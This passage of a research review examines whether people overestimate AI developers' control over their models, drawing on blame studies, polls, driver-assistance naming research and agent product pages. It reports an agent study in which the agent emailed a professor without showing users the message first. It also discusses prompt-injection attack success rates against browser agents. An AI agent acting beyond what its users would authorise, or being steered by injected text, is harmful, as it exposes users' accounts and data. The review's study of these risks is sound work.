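The developer was careless in both versions, and participants gave it similar ratings for causality and blame each time. The experiments are therefore good evidence that people hold developers responsible for what an AI system does, but only weak evidence that people think developers can control it. A better experiment would include a careful developer that ran every known test and still missed the failure. If participants blamed this developer just as much, they would seem to believe that a company can always prevent such harm. If they blamed it much less, the original participants were probably reacting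 to carelessness.

*Who's Sorry Now* (Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues, 2025) studied which apologies people prefer after a chatbot makes a mistake. Its 162 participants also rated, from 1 to 7, how far chatbots control and are responsible for their own decisions and actions. The mean rating was 2.53, so on average participants thought that chatbots have little control or responsibility.

The researchers then sorted the written explanations into categories. About 39% described chatbots as just programmed code, 31% placed control with the humans behind the AI, and 30% described chatbots as machines without consciousness. (These shares correspond to counts out of 195, the number of people recruited before exclusions.)

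The category behind the 31% figure covers users as well as developers, so the figure is not the share who think that developers are in control. One participant in this category wrote that "it is on the creators to make them tools worth using", then added that users should not abuse them. Participants who called chatbots programmed code may have believed more strongly in developer control. One wrote that a chatbot "only does what it is coded to do", which would mean that whoever wrote the code decides what it does.

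But people who say chatbots are "programmed" don't always think they are predictable. Another participant wrote that chatbots are limited by how they are programmed, but also that they "just spit out info in a mostly random pattern". It's hard to say what this person would expect a developer to be able to promise.

Ashktorab's participants mostly denied that chatbots are responsible for what they do, while participants in Carro and Lagnado's first study gave the AI a blame rating of 78 out of 100. But Ashktorab's participants were commenting on chatbots in general, while Carro and Lagnado's had read about an AI that "ultimately decided, autonomously" to rob a bank. The same person might call AI a mere program in the abstract and blame it in a vivid story, so an answer to either kind of question may not reflect a settled belief.

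### Users who think they are in control themselves

Some people believe users have more control than developers do. In *Generative Confidants*, Volpato, Stumpf and DeBruine (2026) studied 24 people, mostly young and living in the UK, who used chatbots such as ChatGPT for emotional support at least once a week. The participants kept diaries for two weeks and then gave interviews.

Of the 24 interviewees, 21 described having control over their conversations. One said that users have to "lead the conversation more or control it", and another liked the chatbot because "I have trained it to respond how I want it to respond". Many thought this made users mainly responsible for bad outcomes. Volpato and colleagues point out that most interviewees took the question of responsibility to be about users in general, and that they might answer differently if a chatbot had harmed them personally.

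These people had some of the control they described. One participant felt disconnected from the chatbot's replies, rewrote the standing prompt and felt better understood the next time. Participants could also read each reply and ignore it if it was wrong, and several said they did not fully trust the replies.

This confidence may not be justified with an agent, which can act before its user has evaluated its decision. In the incident with Yue's inbox, an instruction failed just when it mattered. Someone who feels in control because they write good prompts may never ask what the developer can guarantee, so correcting their view of the developer might not make them more careful. But the evidence comes from 24 frequent users seeking emotional support, so it doesn't establish how common this attitude is among people who give agents access to their accounts.

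### Distrust of AI companies

Few Americans trust AI companies, which might seem to rule out a widespread overestimate of what those companies can control. Anthropic (2026) commissioned the polling firm YouGov to survey 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over in November and December 2025. Only 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution in the survey. The federal government received 20% and independent experts 43%. Anthropic has an interest in how people see the industry, but this result is unfavorable to AI companies.

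Other pollsters have found similar distrust. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a poll published in September, found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Gallup (2026) reported that 27% trusted businesses to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025, though this question covered every business that uses AI. According to The News International's *75% don't trust Anthropic's CEO, new survey finds* (2026), more than three in four young Americans in a CNBC poll did not trust Dario Amodei to act responsibly with AI, and roughly 70% distrusted OpenAI's Sam Altman and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg.

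These questions are about decisions and responsibility, so they mostly measure what people think of the companies' motives and judgement. For example, a woman interviewed by YouGov wanted AI companies to have no role in regulation because "I do not trust them to make decisions not influenced by profits". She could hold this view whether or not she thought the companies could control their models.

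CBS News (2026) asked Americans directly about AI companies' motives in May. It found that 78% thought the companies were trying to give themselves more power, 78% that they were trying to replace human workers, and 71% that they were trying to make scientific and medical advances. Many people must have credited the companies with both selfish and useful aims. These answers don't show whether people expect the companies to succeed in making a model behave as intended.

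### Fear of losing control

Polls about danger are better evidence that people doubt developers' control. Quinnipiac University found in its September poll that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), 69.5% said that using AI in science and technology would have harmful unintended outcomes, so they evidently don't expect everything to go as its designers planned.

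For Slingshot Strategies' *Focus Poll* (2026), 1,087 US adults spoke their answers to open questions about AI into a microphone. A few of them said, without being prompted, that even the people who build AI do not seem to feel in control of it. This is one of the most direct public statements about developer control, but it was rare, while job loss, misinformation and a lack of regulation were among the most common worries. The other respondents did not necessarily believe that the builders were in control, because people asked how they feel about AI will mention only what comes to mind first.

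Many people also want proof of control before companies build more powerful systems. In an October 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to reduce risks from advanced AI, 57% of American adults opposed developing "expert-level AI" under current conditions. According to Public Citizen, this included 17% who thought nobody should ever develop it and 40% who wanted a halt until there was proof of control. The 40% seem to think developers have not yet shown that they could control such a system. They may also think developers could one day prove it, but proving it for a trained model would be much harder than many of them probably realise.

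These fears are mostly about future systems. A person can worry that a superhuman AI will escape human control in ten years and still assume that the email assistant on their phone does only what its maker intended. People can also be concerned about an event without thinking it likely, since a 5% chance of a catastrophe would concern most people.

Many people worry more about the misuse of AI than about losing control of it. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 52% were more worried about humans using AI to do harm, and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing harm. Respondents to Anthropic's survey also worried more about criminal use, surveillance and terrorism than about AI "going rogue". People who fear misuse may think that models generally follow instructions, though they could also think that criminals are more dangerous.

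### Whether people distrust motives but assume ability

People may distrust the companies' motives but assume that the companies could control their models if they chose to, which would reconcile these results. Someone who sees a chatbot misbehave would then conclude that its developer was greedy or careless, without considering that the developer might have tried to control it and failed.

Some of Volpato's participants reasoned in this way. Half of the 24 were concerned that chatbots tell people what they want to hear, and one explained that a company would "lose your customer base" if its AI kept opposing its users. Commercial pressure may well be part of the cause, but the explanation assumes that the chatbot behaves this way because it suits the company. It can't account for behaviour that nobody at the company wanted, such as ChatGPT's use of goblins in its metaphors.

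The remedies that people favour also fit this view. When Anthropic asked respondents what should happen to ensure that AI serves humanity's interests, 47% included holding AI companies legally liable for harm among their top three choices, and 44% included putting safety ahead of growth. Demanding that companies put safety first makes most sense if they could achieve safety by trying harder, but people could also favour this because they think control is difficult and will take a long time. Liability fits either belief too, since a person may want a company to pay for harm it could not have prevented.

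Quinnipiac University's September poll allows a rough check because it asked the same people every question. It found that 74% distrusted the leaders of AI companies and 52% worried more about human misuse than about autonomous agents, so between 26% and 52% of Americans must have held both views. These people are the most likely to distrust companies' motives while assuming that the technology follows instructions. However, the range is wide, and even these people may doubt that companies can control their models.

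The same poll shows a limit to this view. At least 47% of respondents both distrusted the companies' leaders and were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, because the two groups, at 74% and 73% of respondents, must overlap by at least that much.

People can doubt both AI companies' motives and their ability to control AI. California Insider described a poll of Epoch Times readers in which 90% said that profit-driven AI companies could not be relied on to put truth and safety ahead of growth. The readers also overwhelmingly agreed that AI could get out of control, though they are not representative of the public.

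Some people may therefore distrust AI companies' motives while assuming the companies can control their models, especially the products people use today, but nobody has measured how many think this. Pollsters would have to ask the same people whether companies want to prevent a particular failure and whether they could. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI*, a review of opinion research, warns that attitudes to AI have many facets and that "AI" is a shifting concept. A respondent might think of a homework helper in one question and a superhuman machine in the next, so pollsters would also need to name the same product in both questions.

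### Users, non-users and specialists

There is only weak evidence that people who use chatbots often have a better idea of how far companies control them. In Mishra's analysis, 27% of regular users chose word prediction, compared with 28% of all respondents, and 44% of regular users chose the database. Non-users were slightly more likely than users to know what a hallucination is (52% to 49%). These differences are too small to show that users know less, but they are not evidence that using a chatbot teaches people how it produces an answer.

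Frequent users did better on the question about how AI learns to write. They may have learned this from news about AI or from the products themselves. They may also have been better informed from the start, since college graduates did better on that question too. Someone can know that a model was trained on a great deal of text and still think that it stores the text and looks things up.

Heavy users seem to trust AI companies more. The roughly 6% of Anthropic's respondents who used AI every day, both at work and in their personal lives, were more trusting of every institution in the survey, including AI companies, and less worried about every harm listed. Many were probably more optimistic to begin with, since nearly two-thirds described themselves as early adopters of technology, compared with 30% of the public, though experience may also have reassured them. They were still about as likely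 as everyone else to want the government involved in AI (74% against 71%).

Many people who use AI daily still worry about it. In Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026), half of Americans described themselves as worried about AI in August, as did 48% of daily users. Rutgers' daily users are probably a broader group than the 6% in Anthropic's survey, which may explain some of the difference between the two surveys. Neither survey shows whether the less worried users think developers have more control or only find the products useful.

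Comparing people by how much they say they know about AI has a similar problem. The Future of Life Institute (2025) found that younger people, especially young men, were more likely to claim working or advanced knowledge of AI, while over half of those aged 55 and over claimed only a basic understanding. People with higher incomes and college degrees also claimed more knowledge. If those who claim more knowledge have different views on controlling AI, the cause could be their age, sex or income. Many may also know less than they think, since the regular users in Searchlight's survey did not always understand AI.

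Specialists should have a clearer idea of what developers can promise, but there is even less evidence about what they believe. MITRE's *Harris AI Poll* found that technology experts were more willing than the public to use AI. It also asked both groups whether they agreed that "today's AI technologies are safe and secure", but that statement covers every kind of AI and isn't about who makes it safe. Expertise in a related field can also mislead people, as it did the security professionals who expected prompt injection to be as fixable as SQL injection.

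A specialist may be willing to use an agent without having much faith in its developer. Someone who knows how to create a read-only credential can let an agent into their mailbox without trusting its training to stop it from deleting anything. A less technical user who gives the same agent full access may be relying entirely on the company, but both would give the same answer to a poll that asked only whether they were willing to use AI.

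## How product names, descriptions and safety claims shape the belief

People often form a view of an AI product from its name, an advertisement or the company's description before they use it. Some of these messages are false, and others are true but lead people to conclude more than the facts support.

From May 2021 Tesla advertised a driver-assistance system that could make trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat", which its cars could not do. California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025) announced a ruling that the terms "autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" were misleading and broke state law. Tesla had changed its wording by February 2026 but is suing over the ruling, according to heise online's *Tesla sues California agency over FSD false advertising ruling* (2026).

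An AI company that writes "no attack succeeded in our tests" may be telling the truth, but a reader may wrongly take this to mean that no attack can succeed. If the statement is true, a regulator can't correct that misunderstanding by ordering the company to withdraw a false claim.

### What drivers infer from a name

The best evidence on product names comes from driver assistance, where researchers have measured both beliefs and behaviour. They studied Level 2 systems, which steer the car and control its speed while the driver keeps watching the road.

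*What's in a name?* (Teoh, 2020) reports a telephone survey of 2,005 drivers for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). Each driver answered questions about two of five system names, chosen at random, and heard nothing else about the systems. Of those asked about "Autopilot", 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with 33% or fewer for each of the other names, according to IIHS's *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (2019). Tesla told Digital Trends that the survey did not represent Tesla owners or people who had used Autopilot. The objection is fair, since a name probably matters most to people who know little else about the product.

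IIHS later surveyed about 600 owners who regularly used such systems. *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (2022) reports that 53% of Cadillac Super Cruise owners were comfortable treating their cars as fully self-driving, compared with 42% of Autopilot owners and 12% of Nissan ProPILOT Assist owners. Yet drivers who heard only the names had expected much less of "Super Cruise" than of "Autopilot". Super Cruise owners' confidence may have come from the system's hands-free driving or from advertisements that showed drivers clapping along to a song. The three groups of owners also differed in age and sex.

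Singer and Jenness (2020), in *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System*, taught 90 people to use the Level 2 system in the same car, then had them drive with it on a highway for about 35 minutes. Half received training materials that called the system "AutonoDrive" and emphasised what it could do. The other half received materials that called it "DriveAssist" and emphasised its limits and the driver's responsibility. Both sets of materials were accurate and gave the same basic safety information.

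All but two of the 90 participants understood that they had to pay attention to the road at all times, but the AutonoDrive group still expected more of the car than the DriveAssist group did. Both groups had been taught that the system did not respond to vehicles beside the car, yet after the drive only 44% of the AutonoDrive group knew this, compared with 84% of the DriveAssist group. People can evidently accept a general warning and still overestimate what a system will do in a particular situation.

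The two groups also behaved differently. AutonoDrive drivers kept both hands away from the wheel 88% of the time and DriveAssist drivers 77%. The system allowed hands-free driving, so this shows confidence rather than misuse. When the system unexpectedly handed back control, 23% of AutonoDrive drivers and 6% of DriveAssist drivers took more than five seconds to respond. However, the difference was not statistically significant at four seconds, the cutoff Singer and Jenness had chosen. A researcher in the passenger seat also prompted some slow drivers, which makes the result harder to interpret. Both groups used the system for 92–93% of the drive, so the materials affected how closely people supervised it but not how much they used it.

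Experience did not correct these beliefs. The share of DriveAssist drivers who wrongly expected the system to slow down for a tight curve rose from 27% before the drive to 62% after it. The drive had gone well, on a quiet highway where little could have shown them that they were wrong. By contrast, in an earlier simulator study by Beggiato and Krems, which Singer and Jenness describe, people who had read an overstated description of a cruise-control system came to understand it more accurately over three drives. They ended up trusting the system less than people who had read an accurate description.

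Singer and Jenness changed the name and the emphasis together, so they can't tell how much the name contributed to the overestimates. In the AutonoDrive group, 42% thought the name made the system sound more capable than it was. Singer and Jenness suggest that a name may influence even people who recognise it as misleading, but the overestimates could have come mainly from the other 58%.

Tesla now calls its driver-assistance system "Tesla Assisted Driving" on its European websites but still calls it "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" on its US site, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Drops 'Self-Driving' Branding to Appease Europe Regulators* (2026). Comparing European and American drivers would not isolate the effect of the name, because the version that Dutch regulators approved is more restrictive than the American one.

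### Where the comparison with cars fails

Nobody seems to have run a similar experiment on the names of AI agents, and cars are an imperfect guide to them. The drivers were judging what a system could do, not what its maker could guarantee. The limits they misjudged also never changed. The car never responded to vehicles beside it, so its maker could state that in the manual, but an AI developer can't list every email that might mislead an agent.

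A misleading name could do more harm when the product is an agent than when it is a driver-assistance system, although no one has measured this. A driver can see the road and take the wheel within seconds, but an agent's owner may be asleep when it sends a message. Attackers also write emails to trick agents, while people rarely alter roads to trick cars.

### Human-like language

Journalists and companies often write that AI models think, decide or understand. Critics argue that this language misleads people about what the systems are. Between January and May 2026, Hou, Hao and colleagues ran an experiment with 815 people in the US to test whether this language changes people's views of AI (*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, 2026).

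Most participants read seven or eight pages of articles about either language models or recommendation systems, such as those that suggest films. The researchers had edited the articles into two versions, one with human-like language and one without. Participants answered questions before and after reading. For one set of questions, they read about harms, such as a chatbot giving a restaurant's customer the wrong opening hours, and ranked the responsibility of the user, the "developer or deployer" and the AI. They also rated statements about losing control, for example that humans may become unable to turn off advanced AI systems. Other questions covered safety testing, the replacement of human workers and AI's effect on society.

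The human-like language made little or no difference. Hou and colleagues used Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit an effect with how well they fit no effect. Unlike an ordinary significance test, this method can provide evidence that an effect is absent or very small. With both technologies combined, the evidence favoured no effect on 12 of 13 measures, including responsibility and loss of control, and was inconclusive on the other. For language models alone, the evidence favoured no effect on the developer's responsibility and on confidence in safety testing, but was inconclusive on loss of control.

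Both versions of the language-model articles told readers that nobody, including the models' developers, fully understands the models. One version referred to "how they think" and the other to "the mechanisms behind them".

A further 97 people read unedited articles about catastrophic risks from AI. Afterwards they were less positive about AI's effect on society and less confident in safety testing. The safety testing data were about 37 times more likely if views had changed than if they had not. These results suggest that a text's content matters more than whether its language is human-like. But the questions about testing differed before and after reading, and the analysis had no comparison group, so the change in questions may explain some of the drop in confidence. The evidence favoured no change in how responsible these readers held the developer, and it was inconclusive on loss of control.

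The experiment tested a single reading session, and Hou and colleagues note that small effects could build up over years of exposure. It also did not separate beliefs about developers from beliefs about deployers, the businesses that put an AI system to use. Participants who ranked the "developer or deployer" as most responsible may have been thinking of either. Like the studies of blame, the ranking is only weak evidence of who people think could have prevented the harm.

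### Machine, tool or companion

In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) varied the whole description of a language model. In November 2024, they randomly assigned 470 US adults without specialist knowledge to watch one of three short videos or no video. One video presented language models as machines and explained how they generate text. Another presented them as tools and described the tasks they suit. The third presented them as companions with their own intentions.

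Participants rated how much language models have each of 40 mental capacities, such as having intentions or remembering things, on a scale from 1 to 7. Those who saw the companion video gave an average rating of 2.76, and everyone else averaged 2.40. The companion-video group gave higher ratings for thought and emotion, but not for bodily capacities.

They did not trust the models more. Their trust in the models' outputs averaged 4.31, compared with 4.77 for people who saw the tool video. People who saw the tool or machine video were also more confident that they could get a language model to do what they wanted (5.39 and 5.15) than people who saw no video (4.70). A sober description can therefore increase people's confidence in their own control. None of these questions was about the developer. Someone who learns that a model is a machine might conclude that its maker can repair it like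 any other machine. An explanation of how it generates text might also lead them to conclude that nobody can foresee everything it will write.

In August 2025 the researchers repeated the study with 604 new participants and again found that the companion video raised ratings of mental capacities. This time participants also answered eight difficult factual questions with help from a fictitious AI system called Theta. Half of Theta's responses were wrong, and half contradicted themselves.

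Participants chose Theta's answer about 75% of the time, and the video they had watched made no significant difference (the four groups ranged from 74% to 77%). The machine video did make people more cautious about responses that contradicted themselves, and its viewers accepted 57% of these, compared with 62% across all participants. But they accepted 87% of the consistent responses, slightly more than the 85% overall, and half of the consistent responses were wrong.

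A description can thus change what people think a model is without changing how much they rely on it. However, the task had low stakes, and participants could read each response before deciding. These studies did not test different kinds of decisions, such as whether to give an agent a password.

### What product pages promise

Companies that sell agents usually describe both the benefits and the risks, but often in different places. Anthropic launched Claude in Chrome, an agent that works in a person's web browser, with the announcement *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, and has a separate help page, *Use Claude in Chrome safely*. OpenAI launched an agent in July 2025 with *Introducing ChatGPT agent* and explains its risks on a help page, *ChatGPT agent*.

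| Product | Promise in the launch announcement | Qualification on the help page |
|---|---|---|
| Claude in Chrome | A classifier checks each action "to ensure it's safe" | "The risk is not zero", and new kinds of attack may emerge |
| Claude in Chrome | It can use the customer's existing logins to work in internal dashboards and vendor portals | Anthropic strongly advises against using it in work accounts with sensitive company data |
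| ChatGPT agent | "You're always in control", and ChatGPT asks permission before consequential actions | Once signed in to websites, it can reach sensitive data, which creates risks such as prompt injection |

Both companies disclose the danger. Anthropic devotes much of its announcement to prompt injection, and near the end calls it "a moving target". OpenAI acknowledged at launch that its agent's "overall risk profile is higher", as quoted in ITPro's *Everything you need to know about OpenAI's new agent for ChatGPT*. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he would not yet use the agent for "high-stakes uses", according to PC Gamer's *OpenAI just launched its new ChatGPT Agent* (2025). But Anthropic puts the claim about safe actions in the first paragraph of its announcement, while its most practical advice, on which accounts to keep the agent away from, is on the help page, so a customer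 could easily install the product without reading it.

OpenAI's promise that "you're always in control" is about the user's control, and it holds only if the agent identifies which actions are consequential. If the agent misses one, it won't request confirmation, and the user may not know there was anything to stop.

Anthropic's test results show how readers can read too much into a true claim. On the company's original test, no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5, even without additional safeguards. Anthropic then retired that test because it had become too easy, and switched to stronger attacks from professional testers. This time, 3.8% of the attacks that reached Opus 5 succeeded. A customer who took the first result to mean that Opus 5 was immune would have been wrong.

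With the additional safeguards on, no attack in the new test succeeded against Opus 5, and 0.3% succeeded against Claude Fable 5. These results are good evidence that the safeguards help, but they don't support the word "ensure", because a classifier that ensured every action was safe would have stopped the 0.3% too. Anthropic reports that all the successful attacks were in low-severity scenarios.

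### Safety labels and certificates

Words such as "safe", "secure" and "guardrails" can refer to very different protections. An access limit on an agent works much like the physical barrier on a road. But companies also use "guardrails" for classifiers and training, so a customer who pictures a barrier may think the company has ruled out a failure that it has only made rarer.

Few experiments have tested the words companies use to praise their AI products. Hou and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Dorsch and Deroy, which found that labeling AI in cars "trustworthy" or "reliable" had no overall effect on how people judged the products. This is some evidence that people discount a company's praise for its own product. The finding may not apply to agents, and nobody seems to have tested whether the word "secure" makes people expect a guarantee or makes them more willing to connect an account.

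A certificate from an outside body might carry more weight than a company's own label, but customers may struggle to find out what an agent has been certified for. AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent*, an entry in a public database of agents, lists the agent's compliance with existing standards as "unsure, likely same as ChatGPT". Customers need to know what a certificate covers, because an auditor might correctly certify that a company stores its customers' data securely without having examined whether its agent would send that data to a stranger who asked for it in an email.

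## How the belief affects the decision to give an agent access

Someone who overestimates developer control will think a failure is less likely than it is, and may give an agent a password or payment card they would otherwise have withheld. How much worse off this leaves them depends on what they could gain or lose by using the agent.

### When access is worth the risk

Let b be the yearly benefit of some kind of access, p the chance that the agent causes a serious failure during the year, and L the loss from that failure. The expected loss is p × L, so access is worth the risk on average when b is greater than p × L, or equivalently when p is below the break-even probability b/L.

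For example, a self-employed accountant might choose between two ways of connecting an agent to her email. With full access, the agent can read, send and delete mail, which saves her time worth $200 a year, but it could also send a client's tax records to a stranger, which would cost her $20,000. Read-only access is worth $150 a year, and the worst likely failure is a bad summary that makes her miss a deadline, at a cost of $2,000. The accountant thinks the developer has made failures very rare and puts p at 0.1%, but it is really 3%. (All these figures are invented.)

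| | Full access | Read-only access |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly benefit (b) | $200 | $150 |
| Possible loss (L) | $20,000 | $2,000 |
| Break-even probability (b/L) | 1% | 7.5% |
| Net value if p is 0.1%, as she believes | $180 | $148 |
| Net value if p is 3%, as it really is | −$400 | $90 |

She chooses full access because it looks $32 a year better than read-only access. On average, full access costs her $400 a year, while read-only access would have gained her $90, so her mistake costs her $490 a year. She doesn't discover the mistake in most years because nothing goes wrong.

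Full access breaks even at p = 1%, but because she could choose read-only access instead, she should choose full access only if p is below about 0.28%. Compared with read-only access, full access adds $50 of benefit and $18,000 of possible loss, and 50/18,000 is about 0.28%. If p were 0.5%, full access would still gain her $100 a year, but read-only access would gain her $140.

The same error makes precautions look unnecessary. Read-only access is a precaution that costs her $50 a year in lost benefit and protects her from $18,000 of possible loss. If she believes the chance of failure is 0.1%, that protection seems worth only $18 a year, but at the actual 3% it is worth $540. Backups, spending caps and checking messages before they go out can be valued the same way. Someone who thinks failure is 30 times less likely than it is will undervalue these precautions by a factor of 30, so they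 are likely to give an agent more access and take fewer precautions.

People who underestimate developer control make the opposite mistake. If p were really 0.1% and the accountant put it at 10%, she would expect to lose $1,800 a year from full access and $50 from read-only access. She would refuse both and forgo a gain of $180 a year.

A mistaken belief does harm only if it changes what someone does. A person who puts p at 0.01% when it is really 0.2% is wrong by a factor of 20, but full access is the better choice either way. A much smaller error can do harm if it puts the person's estimate on the wrong side of 0.28%, where the better choice changes.

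Experience is unlikely to correct the accountant's belief soon. If her agent handles 50 messages a day, a 3% chance of failure in a year means about one failure in 600,000 messages. About 97 out of 100 customers like her would go a year without a failure, and many of them would probably conclude that the agent was safe.

These calculations are simplified. Someone who would be ruined by a $20,000 loss should accept less risk than the averages suggest. Read-only access prevents some failures entirely, so its p should be lower than that of full access. Few people calculate a break-even probability before connecting an agent, but if they weigh risks even roughly, they should give less access when more is at stake or when an agent seems unreliable. Researchers have tested whether they do.

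### How people respond to stakes and errors

In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) recruited 205 people in the US to train an imaginary personal assistant. In each of 20 questions, the assistant requested certain data for a task such as booking a flight. For each item, participants could always share it, share it this time, refuse this time or never share it. They were more careful when more was at stake, choosing "always share" for 55.6% of entertainment data but only 22.2% of financial data.

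In five of the questions, the assistant also asked for data that it didn't need. In those questions, 25.6% of participants never chose "always share" and 78.8% chose "never share" at least once, compared with 17.2% and 68% in the questions without this error. Wu and colleagues suggest that seeing the assistant make mistakes made some people more cautious.

However, participants had fewer chances to choose "always share" in the five questions with errors than in the other fifteen, which may explain part of the fall in that answer. It can't explain the rise in "never share", but many participants may simply have recognised the unneeded item and refused to share it. The study is good evidence that people react to a bad request, but weaker evidence that they draw conclusions about the agent's future behaviour. It also did not measure what participants thought the developer could control.

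Participants also missed many of the errors, although every question warned them that the agent might ask for the wrong data. About 97% of them shared at least one item that the task did not require. When they mistakenly thought an item was necessary, they shared it about 78% of the time. They were also sometimes too cautious, withholding their Social Security number in 46% of the cases where the task required it.

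Besides what is at stake, whether an action can be undone also seems to matter. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had 20 computer science undergraduates use OpenClaw for five tasks on a study computer, with made-up documents and a test email account. After each task, students rated from 1 to 5 how much they trusted the agent and how much they wanted it to ask before acting. For a task that involved emailing a professor, trust averaged 3.10 and the wish to be asked 4.65. For the other four tasks, average trust ranged from 3.80 to 3.95 and the average wish to be asked from 2.40 to 2.85.

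The researchers had considered checking an assignment before submission to be a higher-stakes task than the email. But in that task the agent only told students which file to submit, and they could check its answer. The agent sent the email without showing it to students first, and all 20 objected. One had told the agent to send the email once it was written, but still thought "there should exist a guardrail" to stop the agent from sending it before a person had reviewed it. Pochampally and colleagues call this reaction delegation regret, which is dissatisfaction that an agent acted beyond what its user would have authorised, even if it did the work well.

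Delegation regret suggests that people can give an instruction while expecting the product to limit how the agent carries it out. Someone who expects this might give an agent permission to send mail and assume it will always ask first. But the students said what a product should do, not what they believed this one would do. They also never decided whether to give the agent access, because the researchers had already set it up.

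The study has other limits. The students all did the tasks in the same order, and they rated the email task the least successful of the five, so the agent's poorer work on it may partly explain their lower trust. They also used a version of the agent that didn't show them emails before sending them. Still, none of the students ruled out using the agent afterwards. Nine would use it only for low-risk personal tasks, and seven for many everyday tasks.

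People who care about the stakes can still misjudge an agent if they can't tell when it is likely to fail. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) studied 248 people who worked with a simulated assistant based on GPT-3.5. The assistant wrote a plan for each of six tasks and then carried it out. The researchers divided participants into four groups by whether they could edit the plan and whether they could correct the assistant's actions as it worked.

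Participants said whether they trusted each plan to produce the correct outcome. The plans were flawed for the three tasks that people in a pilot study had considered riskiest, such as exchanging currency and paying a credit card bill, and correct for the three less risky tasks. Participants who could not edit the plans evidently saw little difference between the flawed and correct ones. Between 79% and 97% of them trusted each flawed plan, and between 81% and 97% trusted each correct one.

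Involving people more did not solve this problem. Participants' trust matched a plan's quality only about half the time, whether or not they could edit the plan. Most of those who could edit did so at least once, but on average their edits made the correct plans slightly worse. Letting participants correct the assistant's actions did not significantly improve their judgement of the results either.

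These results show the risk of trusting plausible plans, but they concern accuracy rather than developer control. Participants were not risking their own money. The study also used GPT-3.5, which is several generations old, so trusting a plan by default is probably safer today. In a questionnaire on trust, participants rated the developers' intentions at 3.61 out of 5 on average. This item measured beliefs about motives, and He and colleagues did not vary what participants learned about the developer.

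### How many people refuse

Many people refuse to give agents risky access, or say that they would. Companies with something to sell sponsored several of the surveys that show this. *US consumers embrace AI agents but fear money risk* (Bacudo, 2026) describes a survey of 2,026 US adults by SEON, which sells fraud prevention. The survey found that 68% used an AI agent for a personal task at least once a week, but 50% were uncomfortable with an agent using their credit card for a purchase they had asked for. Only 15% would share financial information with an agent, and 32% would share no information at all.

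Okta, which sells software for managing logins and permissions, found that 37% of North American consumers were ready to let AI either make final decisions and act for them or handle routine tasks and less important decisions. *Most consumers aren't ready to let AI agents shop unsupervised* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that, for most uses, more than half were willing if they could approve or undo the action. People are also more willing to take advice from an agent than to let it act. In PYMNTS's *79% of Consumers Want AI Credit Agents to Explain Themselves* (2026), 63% of US consumers would let an agent compare credit offers, but only 49% would let it apply for one.

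A Harris Poll survey of 2,065 US adults for Visa suggests that people's willingness to let an agent pay for them also depends on who handles the payment. Bacudo (2026), in *Visa survey finds trust gap in AI-powered payments*, reports that 23% trusted generative AI to make payments for them, while 61% would trust Visa to manage payments by an agent. Visa benefits from this result, the two figures come from different questions, and only about half the sample answered the question about each brand. But if the difference is real, many people would accept an agent's mistakes more readily with a familiar payment company involved. They might expect Visa to block or refund a bad payment, which they could do without trusting the agent's developer.

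These answers fit the idea that people give less access when they have more to lose. They don't show how likely people think a failure is, or whether they blame the developer's limited control. Of SEON's respondents, 20% worried most about a scammer getting into the agent or their accounts, and another 20% about the agent sharing their information without permission. Some people who say they are uncomfortable may still give an agent their card when they are in a hurry.

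Some people who are willing to give an agent access may find that their bank doesn't allow it. JPMorgan Chase blocks AI agents from shopping with credit card details that customers have given them, according to PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards* (2026). The customer's beliefs about the developer then don't affect whether an agent can shop this way.

People who give an agent full access will tend to be those who think failure least likely, so they may not be cautious even if most people are. Suppose five people face the accountant's choice. The true chance of failure is 3%, and they estimate it at 0.1%, 0.2%, 3%, 10% and 20%. Their average estimate is nearly 7%, so a poll that reported only the average would suggest that people are too cautious. Yet the first two underestimate the danger by a factor of at least 15, and they are the most exposed because they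 choose full access. The third chooses read-only access, and the last two give no access.

### Other reasons for giving access

Someone can also give an agent full access without overestimating developer control. Each belief in this table would lead the accountant to choose full access, but only one is about the developer's control.

| Explanation | What she believes | Full access seems worth | Read-only access seems worth |
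|---|---|---|---|
| Developer control | The chance of failure is only 0.1% | $180 | $148 |
| Convenience | The chance is 3%, but full access saves her $1,000 of time a year | $400 | $90 |
| Ignorance of what she granted | The chance is 3%, but full access could cost her only $2,000 | $140 | $90 |
| Expected compensation | The chance is 3%, but the company will refund 95% of any loss | $170 | $147 |
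| Her own supervision | The chance is 3%, but she will stop 95% of failures in time | $170 | $147 |

Convenience has some influence on the decision. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 289 US adults who had used AI. Participants rated, from 0 to 4, how much of each of nine tasks they would want an AI agent to do, from booking travel to managing money. People who expected to save money wanted the agent to do more. Webster (2026), in *Who Really Wants an AI Personal Assistant?*, reports that experience with AI and "pressure" predict who is ready to hand over control first.

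Yet most people may not value convenience enough to justify a large risk. Wheeler and colleagues also asked what respondents would pay for an automated version of each task, and the median answer was $5 a month. If that is all the help is worth, b is $60 a year, and access that puts $20,000 at risk breaks even at a 0.3% chance of failure. Someone who knew the chance was 3% should refuse. This estimate is rough, because an agent may do many tasks for one person, and people often value a service at more than they say they would pay for it.

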